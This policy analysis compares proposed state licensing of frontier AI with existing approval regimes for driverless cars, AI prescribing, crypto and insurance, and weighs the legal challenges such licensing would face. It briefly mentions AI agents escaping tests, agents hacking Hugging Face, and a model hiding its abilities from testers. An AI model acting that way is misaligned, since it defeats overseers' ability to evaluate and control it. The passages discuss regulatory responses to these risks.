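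The bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a small company whose AI program stored patient records would need a licence. Most general chatbots would probably need one too, because the definition includes systems that influence healthcare or assist government decisions, "on purpose or without purpose". A frontier developer could generally train a model without a licence, but would need one to operate it in New York, even privately. Autonomous weapons would require a licence before development.

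New York's secretary of state would decide on applications and could ignore the recommendations of an advisory council. The council's 16 members would be the secretary, 11 other state officials and four people from the AI industry, with no seat reserved for an independent safety researcher.

The secretary could refuse a licence if the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not inspire public confidence. This tests the people behind the company more than the model, so their reputation might decide the outcome regardless of whether the model is harmless or could help someone make a pathogen. The Department of State could add tests of the model by regulation, but the bill does not require any. The bill also sets no deadline for deciding a first licence application, so the secretary could block a company by not answering.

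The 2025 version, which kept the title *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act*, has more precise rules for later changes. A company needs written consent before it puts a modified or upgraded system into use. If the secretary does not answer within 30 business days, the change counts as approved, unless the secretary extends the deadline by up to 30 more. Review of a rewrite that amounts to a new version can take up to 180 business days, or more than eight months, with a possible extension of another 180 days. A frontier developer that releases several models a year could have its next model ready before the secretary has decided on the last one.

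These rules apply to changes in source code, which is a serious mistake in a law about modern AI. Developers often make a model more capable through further training, which changes its weights but may not change the source code. A company could argue that such a model needed no new approval. The bill also requires consent for "upgrades", which give a system new functions, but exempts "updates", which include any change intended to increase its functionality. Many changes fit both definitions.

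The bill bans five types of system outright:

- systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways
- systems that inflict physical or emotional harm without a law enforcement or self-defence justification
- systems that predict what individuals will do and act on the prediction in ways that unlawfully harm their interests
- systems that obtain or share sensitive data illegally
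- autonomous weapons without meaningful human control

The secretary could order a company to stop developing or operating a banned system, and the company would have to comply before it could ask for a hearing. Knowingly operating one would be a felony. After a public hearing, the secretary could still authorise a banned system for use by the state or under the state's close supervision.

The secretary could also suspend any licence for up to 30 days without a hearing if there was a substantial risk of public harm. This power would resemble an emergency order and is easier to justify than the rest of the bill because it is temporary and depends on a specific danger.

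The bill has made almost no progress. The New York State Assembly's *A08195 Summary* lists no matching bill in the Senate, and LegiScan's *NY A08195* records that the first version died after its referral to the Assembly's science and technology committee in January 2024. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A03356* (2025) shows that Vanel introduced it again on January 27, 2025. Legilist's *A 3356* lists the new version as still in committee, with its latest action on January 7, 2026. By then the legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which covers far fewer companies and requires much less of them.

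### Illinois, Utah and the spread of disclosure laws

Illinois has followed California and New York with SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch. It is another disclosure law and gives the state no power to approve models. In February 2026, Utah was considering a bill that drew on the California and New York laws. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026), by three employees of the AI governance company Trustible, predicts that many states will copy those laws instead of writing their own. CSIS's finding that the most demanding state bills failed supports this prediction. Each new copy makes disclosure the normal approach and a state licensing requirement harder to pass, because developers can point to states that manage without one.

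States that copy only the disclosure rules may have no specialists to read the reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and does not limit this to bodies in New York. It exempts the shared reports from New York's public records law but cannot exempt them from another state's, so DIGIT might hesitate to send sensitive details to a state without similar protection. Where that is not a problem, other states could get reports sooner. If a developer reported an incident to New York after three days and DIGIT forwarded the report at once, California would have it 12 days before its own deadline.

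## State regulators that already hold approval powers

States already decide in advance whether companies may run driverless taxis, let software prescribe medicine, trade virtual currency or raise insurance rates. The records of four such regimes show how long state officials take to decide and how well they get reliable information from the companies they regulate.

### Permits for driverless cars

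Since 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued permits for cars with no human driver. A company first tests with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and then applies for a deployment permit, which lets it serve the public. Rules adopted in April 2026 require makers of ordinary cars to complete 50,000 test miles at each stage and makers of heavy trucks to complete 500,000, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

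Few companies reach the last stage, deployment. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* counted 31 companies with permits to test with a safety driver, six with permits for driverless testing and three with deployment permits. Some of the others were held back by something other than the permit requirements, since 20 companies with testing permits did no testing on public roads that year.

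A deployment application must include a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for the conditions in which it will drive. The California DMV can consult outside experts about the safety case. Its *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8* requires the department to approve a complete application if testing has satisfied it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act used almost the same standard for AI models, and critics called it vague. The standard is easier to apply to cars, because officials can compare a driverless car's crashes with those of human drivers, while nobody has a similar baseline for a model that might help make a pathogen.

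The application fee is $3,275, perhaps enough to pay an outside expert for a day or two. Ramarao's measure would have charged OpenAI up to $100,000 per application.

A company with a deployment permit needs new approval before it makes certain changes, including driving in a new area or on a new type of road, raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, adding a vehicle model, or changing the hours of operation. The company must normally drive another 25,000 test miles first. These triggers are much clearer than the ballot measures' definitions of a capability expansion, because anyone can check whether a car is on a freeway. But they mostly cover where and when the car drives. The list does not include a software update that changes how the car behaves at every junction, which is the closest equivalent to a new version of an AI model.

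### A second regulator and a second wait

A driverless taxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) before it can charge passengers. The DMV decides whether the cars are safe on the road, and the CPUC reviews matters such as how the company protects passengers from harassment and helps them in an emergency. The dates in the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) show how long Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, waited for this second approval.

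| Waymo's request | Filed with the CPUC | Approved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service, in and near San Francisco | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 days |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 days |
| San José and nearby areas | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 days |
| More of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 days |

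These waits do not include the DMV's own review. Only one of the four would have fit within the 45 days in Oldham's measure, and two within the 90 days in Ramarao's.

The latest request took so long partly because the CPUC's staff waited 93 days before asking Waymo for more information about children riding alone and disruptions such as power cuts. Waymo answered in two weeks, and the staff took another 91 days to approve the plan. The questions were reasonable, but a regulator with a 45-day limit would have lost the chance to ask them.

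Dividing the work between two agencies also made it hard for outsiders to object. San Diego's transit agency warned that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks and that local governments had no say over where the cars went. The CPUC staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that local control was a question for general rulemaking. The reply was legally sound, but it meant that the agency's objection was not considered in the decision that would bring the cars to San Diego. Critics of an AI company could face the same problem if one state body approved its safety plan and another approved its releases.

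### What Cruise did not show the DMV

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met officials from the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's (2023) order suspending Cruise's driverless testing permit, the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and the company did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of that movement from another government agency. It asked for the full video, received it on October 13, and suspended the permit eleven days later.

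The California DMV suspended Cruise because of both the car's behaviour and the missing information. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites a finding that the cars were not safe for the public and a rule against misrepresenting safety information. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise never regained its permission to operate without a driver. General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service.

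The CPUC separately fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information. This was the maximum allowed, at $7,500 for each of 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). Its parent company, General Motors, could easily afford that, so the fine alone would have given Cruise little reason to be candid. The threat of losing a permit was a much stronger reason, but Cruise withheld the information anyway.

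The main lesson for an AI regulator is that it can have the power to approve without the information needed to use it. The DMV could stop every driverless Cruise car in the state, but it had to rely on the company's account of what one car had done. It learned the truth because the accident happened on a public street and another agency knew more. If a model escaped its restrictions during a company's internal test, there might be no outside witness. An AI regulator would need direct access to test logs, or its own people inside the company, as California's AB 1 proposes.

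An AI law could copy a cheaper safeguard from the current self-driving rules. A company can lose its permit solely for ignoring a DMV request for information or missing the deadline. California's attorney general could not make a similar threat when he subpoenaed OpenAI.

### Blind spots after approval

The old rules also required less information once a company began serving the public. Companies that were testing had to send the DMV crash reports, but companies with deployment permits did not, although federal rules still required reports and the DMV received the crash data. Neither group had to report cars that stalled in traffic. The department learned of these stalls only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

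Stalled cars became a serious problem during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Companies must now report stalled cars, and since July 2026 they have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

Staged testing would probably not have revealed this, because a few test cars on an ordinary day cannot show what a large fleet does when the traffic lights fail. Test miles also reveal little about rare disasters. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a car could complete 50,000 test miles without killing anyone and still be far more dangerous than a human driver. A short trial of an AI model with a few users would have the same limits. A regulator that relies on staged testing therefore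 has to keep monitoring after the final stage.

### From suspension to smaller penalties

For years the DMV's only formal penalties were suspending or revoking a permit. When Cruise cars blocked emergency vehicles and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the department thought suspension too drastic and instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet. The pedestrian was injured less than two months later. Halving the fleet made such an accident less likely on any given day, but it didn't change how the cars drove.

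By June 2026, the DMV had taken formal action against only two companies, according to the California State Assembly. The other was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit, but federal investigators were the ones who traced the crash to small rounding errors that had made the driving software shut down. A state AI regulator would face harder technical questions and might have no federal agency to answer them.

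The 2026 rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet, area, hours or types of road. The department took 20 months to finish the rules after publishing its first draft in August 2024. Frontier developers can release several models in that time, so it would be risky for an AI regulator to start with only the power to refuse approval and hope to add milder powers later.

The DMV has already used its new powers against Waymo. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and a software recall. The DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways on November 11, but the public did not hear about it until November 17, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

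The DMV acted after the latest freeway incidents even though, according to Waymo, no one was hurt. California's AI disclosure law covers far fewer near misses, and it did not require a report when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

The freeway ban also lasts until Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo could ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the order stays in force while it waits. The hearing officer is the department's director or one of its employees. The ballot measures' emergency orders would have expired after 10 or 14 days unless the regulator obtained an extension. The DMV's version is better for public safety when the company knows more than the regulator, because the company has to produce the evidence. It is also easier to abuse, because the department that issued the ban decides when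 the evidence is good enough.

### Utah's exceptions for AI

Utah approves some uses of AI by temporarily relaxing laws that would otherwise forbid them. Only licensed professionals may prescribe medicine, for example, so a company whose software prescribes by itself needs an exception. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates these exceptions, called "regulatory mitigation agreements", but it cannot grant one without the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

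The first agreements, in 2024 and 2025, covered a mental health app for teenagers and a system that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. A physician had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10 percent would be sampled after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

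In October the state went further and let Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and physicians' supervision loosens in three stages, as described by Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it.
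- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla lasts 12 months from the launch. Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and all parties must consent in writing to any amendment to the proposal. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the AI causes. The agreement is expressly not an "endorsement or approval" of the technology, but in practice it works much like a licence because the company could not lawfully offer the service without it.

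Utah's pilots are a good model of staged permission. Physicians can correct the AI's mistakes before they reach the first patients, and the state must decide again whether the company can continue after a year. The company can also start quickly, which may make it more willing to accept close supervision.

The samples are small, though. Even if none of the first 100 patients suffered a serious error, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. That evidence may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be far too weak for a frontier model if the feared event might happen once in a million uses.

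Utah's experience also raises the question of who should judge the evidence. On April 20, 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter strongly recommending suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which had been running since January, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state responded the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), thanking the members for their expertise and addressing their concerns. By October, Utah had added three more pilots, for acne, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

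The board had medical knowledge but no veto. The AI office had a say in the decision, and one of its three official objectives is to foster innovation, so it has some reason to want its pilots to succeed. The board has a competing interest, because cheap AI prescriptions compete with doctors. An AI commission would have a similar problem in choosing its experts. Former employees of frontier developers may be too sympathetic to them, while those who have spent years campaigning against the developers may be too hostile.

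### New York's virtual currency licence

New York has required a licence for most virtual currency businesses since 2015. The Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's new AI office, DIGIT, issues the licence. A company must apply if it stores, exchanges or transmits virtual currency for customers in New York. It must show that it has enough capital, protects its computer systems and guards against money laundering.

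The regulation comes close to requiring approval for capability expansions. A licensed company needs the department's written consent before it offers a materially new product or makes a material change to an existing one. For example, an exchange would need consent before it started lending out its customers' coins.

The department is supposed to decide on a licence within 90 days of receiving a complete application. But it determines when an application is complete and can extend the deadline, so the limit gives companies little protection. Circle received the first licence in September 2015. Coinbase, one of the largest American exchanges, received its licence in January 2017, about 17 months after the deadline for existing businesses to apply. By mid-2020 the department had approved only about two dozen companies.

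Businesses that had applied by the 2015 deadline could keep operating while they waited for a decision. This spared New Yorkers a sudden shutdown, but it favoured existing companies, because new ones had to wait before they could start. Several exchanges, including Kraken and Bitfinex, left the state instead of applying. In 2020 the department offered newcomers a conditional licence if they worked with a company that already had a full one. PayPal entered the market this way.

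The evidence on consumer protection is mixed. New York had never licensed FTX, the exchange that collapsed in November 2022, so the licence requirement probably saved many residents from losing money there. But in the same month, customers of Gemini's Earn programme, in which at least 29,000 New Yorkers had invested, lost access to their deposits. New York regulated Gemini but not Genesis Global Capital, the firm that had borrowed the customers' coins. In 2024 the department reached a settlement that required Gemini to return at least $1.1 billion to Earn customers, a remedy that would have been harder to get from an unlicensed foreign exchange. These two cases are too few to measure the licence's overall benefit.

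The most useful lesson for AI is that a regulator needs enough money to hire specialists. When the department began licensing virtual currency companies, it could not charge them for supervision, as it could banks and insurers. The legislature gave it that power only in 2022. A regulator that cannot afford enough specialists has to make its decisions either slowly or superficially. New York avoided this mistake with DIGIT, which developers pay for. But if the legislature gave the office approval powers before it had adequate technical staff, developers could expect waits like Coinbase's.

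### Insurance rates under Proposition 103

Proposition 103 shows what can happen to a deadline meant to force a regulator to act. California voters adopted it in 1988 as an initiative statute, the same type of law as the AI measures. It requires insurers to get the state insurance commissioner's approval before changing their rates for cars, homes and most other property. It also made the commissioner an elected official.

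A proposed rate counts as approved 60 days after public notice unless the commissioner decides to hold a hearing or grants a consumer's request for one. The commissioner must grant a timely request if the proposed increase in personal rates exceeds 7 percent. A second limit applies 180 days after the application arrives, with exceptions for hearings and extraordinary circumstances.

Insurers often give up their right to deemed approval. An insurer that insisted on the 60 days could face a formal hearing, which might last longer and end in refusal, so it usually makes sense to waive the deadline and negotiate. The 60-day rule can therefore have little effect, and large requests can take most of a year. State Farm's California home insurer asked for a 30 percent increase in June 2024, and the commissioner approved an interim increase of 17 percent in May 2025, though this case was unusual because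 the Los Angeles fires struck in the meantime.

The same could have happened under Oldham's AI Safety Commission. On day 40 of a 45-day review, the commission could have told a developer that it would issue a delay order unless the developer agreed to extend the review by a month. A developer facing up to 180 days of delay would probably have agreed. A deemed approval rule therefore protects a company only if the company is willing to hold the regulator to the deadline. Requiring the regulator to publish how long each decision took, including any time the company had waived, would at least make the real delays visible.

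The 7 percent threshold has also led many insurers to request increases of 6.9 percent. An insurer that needed a 20 percent increase could reach it with three such requests, although each would take time. AI developers could respond to a numerical threshold in the same way. If a 50 percent increase in training compute required approval, a company might plan a series of models that each used 49 percent more than the last.

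Proposition 103 probably produced some of the large savings for drivers that the regime's supporters point to, but the comparison below cannot show how much. The Consumer Federation of America, which favours rate regulation, found in 2013 that average spending on car insurance had fallen slightly in California between 1989 and 2010, while it had risen by about 43 percent nationwide. A 1988 ruling by the state's supreme court also lowered costs in California, by making it harder for accident victims to sue other drivers' insurers.

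Home insurance has gone much worse. Allstate stopped selling new home policies in California in 2022, and State Farm did the same in May 2023. State Farm blamed construction costs, the growing risk of catastrophes and the price of reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy. Strict rate control made these problems harder to solve. Until the end of 2024, California made insurers estimate wildfire losses from at least 20 years of past losses instead of models of future risk, so permitted rates lagged behind the risk.

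The economic study *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, by Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva, supports this explanation. It found that home insurers in strictly regulated states raised rates less often and by smaller amounts after losses. The insurers made up for this by raising rates in less regulated states, so one state's controls imposed costs on people in other states.

Approval seems to have worked better for car insurance, where risks change slowly, than for home insurance in a period of worsening fires. That is a bad sign for AI, where risks change faster than in either. An AI regulator that judged new models by fixed tests would soon have the same trouble as an insurance regulator that prices fire risk from past losses. Oldham's measure would have had this problem from the start, because the leading models had already outgrown all four of its benchmarks.

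### Why a model is harder to control than a car

All four regimes regulate something that happens inside the state. California can protect its residents from Waymo's cars by controlling its own roads, because a car in Phoenix cannot hit someone in San Francisco. But a model trained in Texas can help someone attack a Californian hospital even if its developer has never sold anything in California. A state can restrict a model's sale and use within its borders, but people elsewhere could still use the model to harm its residents.

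The consequences of a company's departure therefore depend on the industry. When an insurer leaves California, homeowners lose a source of coverage, but the insurer can no longer overcharge them. When a virtual currency exchange leaves New York, it stops taking New Yorkers' deposits. If an AI developer moved its training to another state, California would lose its best chance to inspect the model, but Californians would face much the same risk from it.

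Mistakes with frontier models are also harder to reverse. Waymo could take its cars off the freeways within days, and Utah can let Nolla's agreement expire. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, no regulator can recall every copy. This is an argument for reviewing a model before release, or even before training, although training is the step a company can most easily move out of the state.

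Staged permission may also do less to limit the risk from a powerful model. A bad acne prescription harms one patient, so limiting the pilot to 100 patients limits the total damage. But a single user of a powerful model might be able to cause a disaster, even if only 100 people have access. Stages would still help with common harms, and with dangerous users if the developer carefully vetted the first 100 users.

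One state's decision can still affect a company's behaviour elsewhere. After California's freeway ban, Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every US market, although the DMV has no authority outside California. The company said that it had "temporarily restricted freeway operations", according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). Waymo would have struggled to explain why cars that California considered an imminent hazard were safe on a freeway in Arizona. An AI developer might find it just as awkward to release a model in 49 states after California had published its reasons for refusing it, but California's decision would not require the developer to withhold the model elsewhere.

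## Whether a state approval power would survive in court and in Congress

No state has had the power to approve frontier models, so no court has ruled on one. The closest guidance comes from older cases about pork, encryption software and building permits, and from two lawsuits that xAI brought against state AI laws in 2026. A carefully drafted approval power would probably survive most constitutional challenges. Congress is a greater threat than the courts because it could end such a power with one clause in a federal law.

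### Interstate commerce after the pork case

The US Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. A developer would argue that it sells one model nationwide, so a refusal in California would force it to withhold the model everywhere or maintain a separate version for that state. xAI made a similar argument against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, complaining that the law applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

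The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in very small pens. Farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost because the state imports almost all its pork, but the justices rejected the idea that a state law is usually invalid if it has large effects in other states. Farmers could meet California's terms or sell their pork elsewhere, and a developer would have the same choice.

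Developers could still rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a neutral law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The pork producers lost this argument five to four, and the majority disagreed about why. Delaying a model that cost billions of dollars by six months could be a heavier burden than requiring larger pig pens. But protecting residents from physical harm is a more traditional reason for state regulation than improving the treatment of pigs in other states.

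The objection is therefore weak against an approval requirement for models sold or used in California. It would be much stronger if California tried to stop a company with no staff or customers there from training a model in Texas, because the ruling in *Ross* did not extend to laws that directly regulate business with no connection to the state.

The relocation clause in Oldham's AI Safety Commission measure is also vulnerable. It would let the commission attach conditions when a company moved its main research operations out of California. In *Pike*, the Court struck down an Arizona order requiring a grower to pack its melons in Arizona instead of at its plant in California, and was particularly suspicious of laws that keep business operations inside a state. A condition that protected Californian users might survive, but one that made the move slower or more expensive would look like Arizona's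 order.

### Is a model speech?

If releasing a model is speech, requiring approval first is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. In its lawsuit against Colorado, xAI argued that even developing a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

The most helpful case for developers is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A state would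 make the same argument about a model that can break into hospital computers.

How strong the speech claim is depends on what the company wants to do:

- **Publishing weights** is closest to *Bernstein*, because the company gives information to anyone who wants it. Oldham's measure requires notice before a company publishes its weights, and this is probably the approval trigger most exposed to a First Amendment challenge.
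- **Selling access** is a mixed case. A company that decides how its model should answer political questions is doing something like editing, but a customer's AI agent that books flights is mostly providing a service.
- **Training** produces billions of numbers that nobody can read, so it is hard to identify an audience. Developers would reply that the First Amendment also protects the creation of information, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011).
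- **Internal use** for research has the weakest claim, since the company may not be communicating with anyone outside it.

The legal risk also depends on the reason for a refusal. A court would probably apply its strictest test if a commission delayed a model for being too good at persuading voters, because the commission would be regulating the effect of words. Delaying a model because the model's agents kept escaping from tests would be regulating conduct. Oldham's category of threats to democratic integrity therefore carries more legal risk than his category of safety risks.

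A court could also decide the case on procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court if they wanted to keep a film banned, and to prove their case there. If judges treated models like films, Ramarao's Oversight Board would fail this test because it could extend its 90-day review without limit. Oldham's 45-day limit comes closer to passing, but a company would have to go to court itself.

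xAI's other lawsuit shows how unsettled the question is. In July 2026 the company challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. The judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win on free speech, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records. xAI appealed the same day. The Justice Department had supported the company, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*. A developer that wanted to stop an approval law before it took effect would have to sue soon after it passed, or it might have to comply for years while the case went on.

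### Permit conditions and settled agreements

The government must pay for property it takes, and it cannot avoid paying by demanding property in return for a permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they let the public walk across their land. The Supreme Court held that such a condition needs an "essential nexus", a real connection to the harm the project would cause. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that the condition must be roughly proportional to that harm. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) applied these limits to conditions imposed by legislatures as well as by officials, so putting a condition in a ballot measure would not exempt it from them.

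A developer could argue that a commission does the same thing when it requires the company to pay displaced workers before training a larger model. The state's best reply is that all three cases were about land. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court let the government require a pesticide maker to hand over trade secrets to get its product registered, because the company knew the terms when it applied. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to raisin growers and held that they did not have to surrender part of their crop for the right to sell the rest.

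A frontier model that could help someone make a weapon is dangerous, so it is more like a pesticide than a raisin. The takings objection is therefore weak against requirements to test a model or secure its weights, which cost money but transfer no property. It is stronger against requirements to pay compensation, particularly for losses the company did not cause.

The Constitution also restricts laws that impair existing contracts, and Ramarao's measure would have added a huge fee and a new regulator to the agreement OpenAI signed with California in October 2025. Courts normally give a state some freedom to change contracts for a good public purpose, but they are more sceptical when the state changes its own contracts. This objection would not apply to Anthropic, which has no such agreement.

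### Who governs a Delaware company's directors

Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among its directors, officers and shareholders. Without the rule, directors could owe one set of duties in Delaware and a conflicting set in California. Delaware's Supreme Court applied the rule in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), refusing to give an investor a separate vote on a merger even though a California statute would have provided one. California's courts usually follow the rule but have made exceptions. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), a chief executive claimed that a Delaware company had fired him for reporting possible illegal conduct. A California appeals court applied California law to the claim because that law protects the wider public.

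Under the rule, a company must still obey laws about how it treats outsiders, such as California's pollution rules, but difficulty arises when a regulator tells directors how to reach their decisions.

Oldham's proposed Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission is therefore the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. Suppose Anthropic's board decided that releasing a model served its public benefit and the commission disagreed. If the commission refused approval because the model could help someone make a pathogen, it would be regulating the company's conduct. But refusing because the board had given too much weight to investors would replace Delaware's rule on directors' duties with the commission's own.

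Ramarao's rule that three-quarters of a nonprofit's directors must be independent has the same weakness, since the OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit. California has a stronger interest in this case because the Foundation holds charitable assets in the state. Except for its vague duty to "maintain distributed governance", Oldham's AI Safety Commission mostly avoids the problem by regulating models.

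A company would have a good chance of winning this argument, but it would gain little, because a court could strike down the powers over governance and leave the power over models in place.

### How Oldham drafted against these objections

Oldham wrote defences into the AI Safety Commission measure against every main objection except the internal affairs rule. The table shows what the commission would have given up in return.

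| Objection | Defence in the measure | What the commission loses |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on interstate commerce | Orders may cover only activity in California, activity that uses Californian staff or facilities, and direct effects on Californian users | Control over companies' conduct elsewhere |
| Pressure to change a model nationally | Companies may meet their duties with safeguards for California alone | The power to insist on a safer model for everyone |
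| Free speech | Approvals concern a system's capabilities and safety, not its viewpoint, and content-based orders face strict scrutiny | Some power over political manipulation |
| Takings | Payments and other mitigation duties need a nexus to the company's harm and rough proportionality to it | The benefit of the doubt, because courts decide proportionality afresh |

These clauses would help, but judges decide for themselves what a law does, so a statement that the measure regulates products would not bind them. The nexus clause, however, gives companies a right they could enforce even if the Constitution did not require it. Oldham probably conceded more here than he needed to, since the Supreme Court has applied the test only to land.

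The clause on federal law would let federal law displace the measure only if Congress expressly said so or if a company could not obey both laws. But federal law also displaces state laws that obstruct its purposes, and a state cannot opt out of that rule. Another part of the same clause reflects that rule by making the measure yield wherever it would "frustrate" federal requirements.

A severability clause is an instruction to courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. Oldham's also lists registration, the commission itself, the safety risk category and the penalties as core provisions that should survive if others are struck down. It omits the section on certificates, delay orders and emergency orders. If a court struck down that section, the commission would continue to register companies and collect their fees but could no longer hold back a model.

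### Could the commission still reduce a risk that arises in training?

Suppose a company with engineers in San Francisco trains a model at a data centre in Texas, and the model learns to hide its abilities from testers. The best remedy would probably be to change the training. Oldham's measure forbids the commission to require that change as a condition of approval, unless the training takes place in California on Californian infrastructure or uses data taken illegally from Californian users. A developer could avoid the first exception by renting chips in another state.

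The commission could still delay the training run, because the engineers who direct it work in California. It would first have to make the usual findings, including that a certified rival had shown a better practice. But a delay order must specify how the company can fix the problem, and the commission could not specify different training. The company could offer closer monitoring of Californian users instead.

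The commission would have one good reason to reject that offer. A safeguard limited to California counts only if it gives residents "equivalent protection", and monitoring users in Los Angeles does not stop someone in Nevada from using the model to attack a Los Angeles hospital. Even if the commission rejected the plan, it could not order the retraining that would solve the problem, and the company could apparently proceed after 180 days.

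The measure works better for risks in how a company handles a model. The commission could demand stronger isolation when staff in California test AI agents, tighter security for the weights, or outside monitoring of internal use. An emergency order might even stop a training run that threatened an imminent loss of control. These powers could have reduced the risk of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but they would do little to make the model itself safer.

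Much of this weakness was unnecessary. The California law in *Ross* regulated how farmers in Iowa raised pigs by controlling what they could sell in California. The state could probably also bar a company from selling a model there unless it had followed certain safety practices in training, wherever the training took place. A company could avoid this rule by not selling the model in California, so the rule would not cover a model used only for the company's own research.

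### The executive order and the Justice Department

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The attorney general created it in January through a memorandum to Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). CSIS notes that the order also raised the possibility of restricting federal funds for states with "onerous" AI laws. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify such laws by March 11.

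None of this cancels a state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must refer the law to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must order the state to stop enforcing it. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right about a president acting alone, but a federal agency can displace state law if Congress has authorized it to. Congress has not clearly given any agency that authority over frontier AI.

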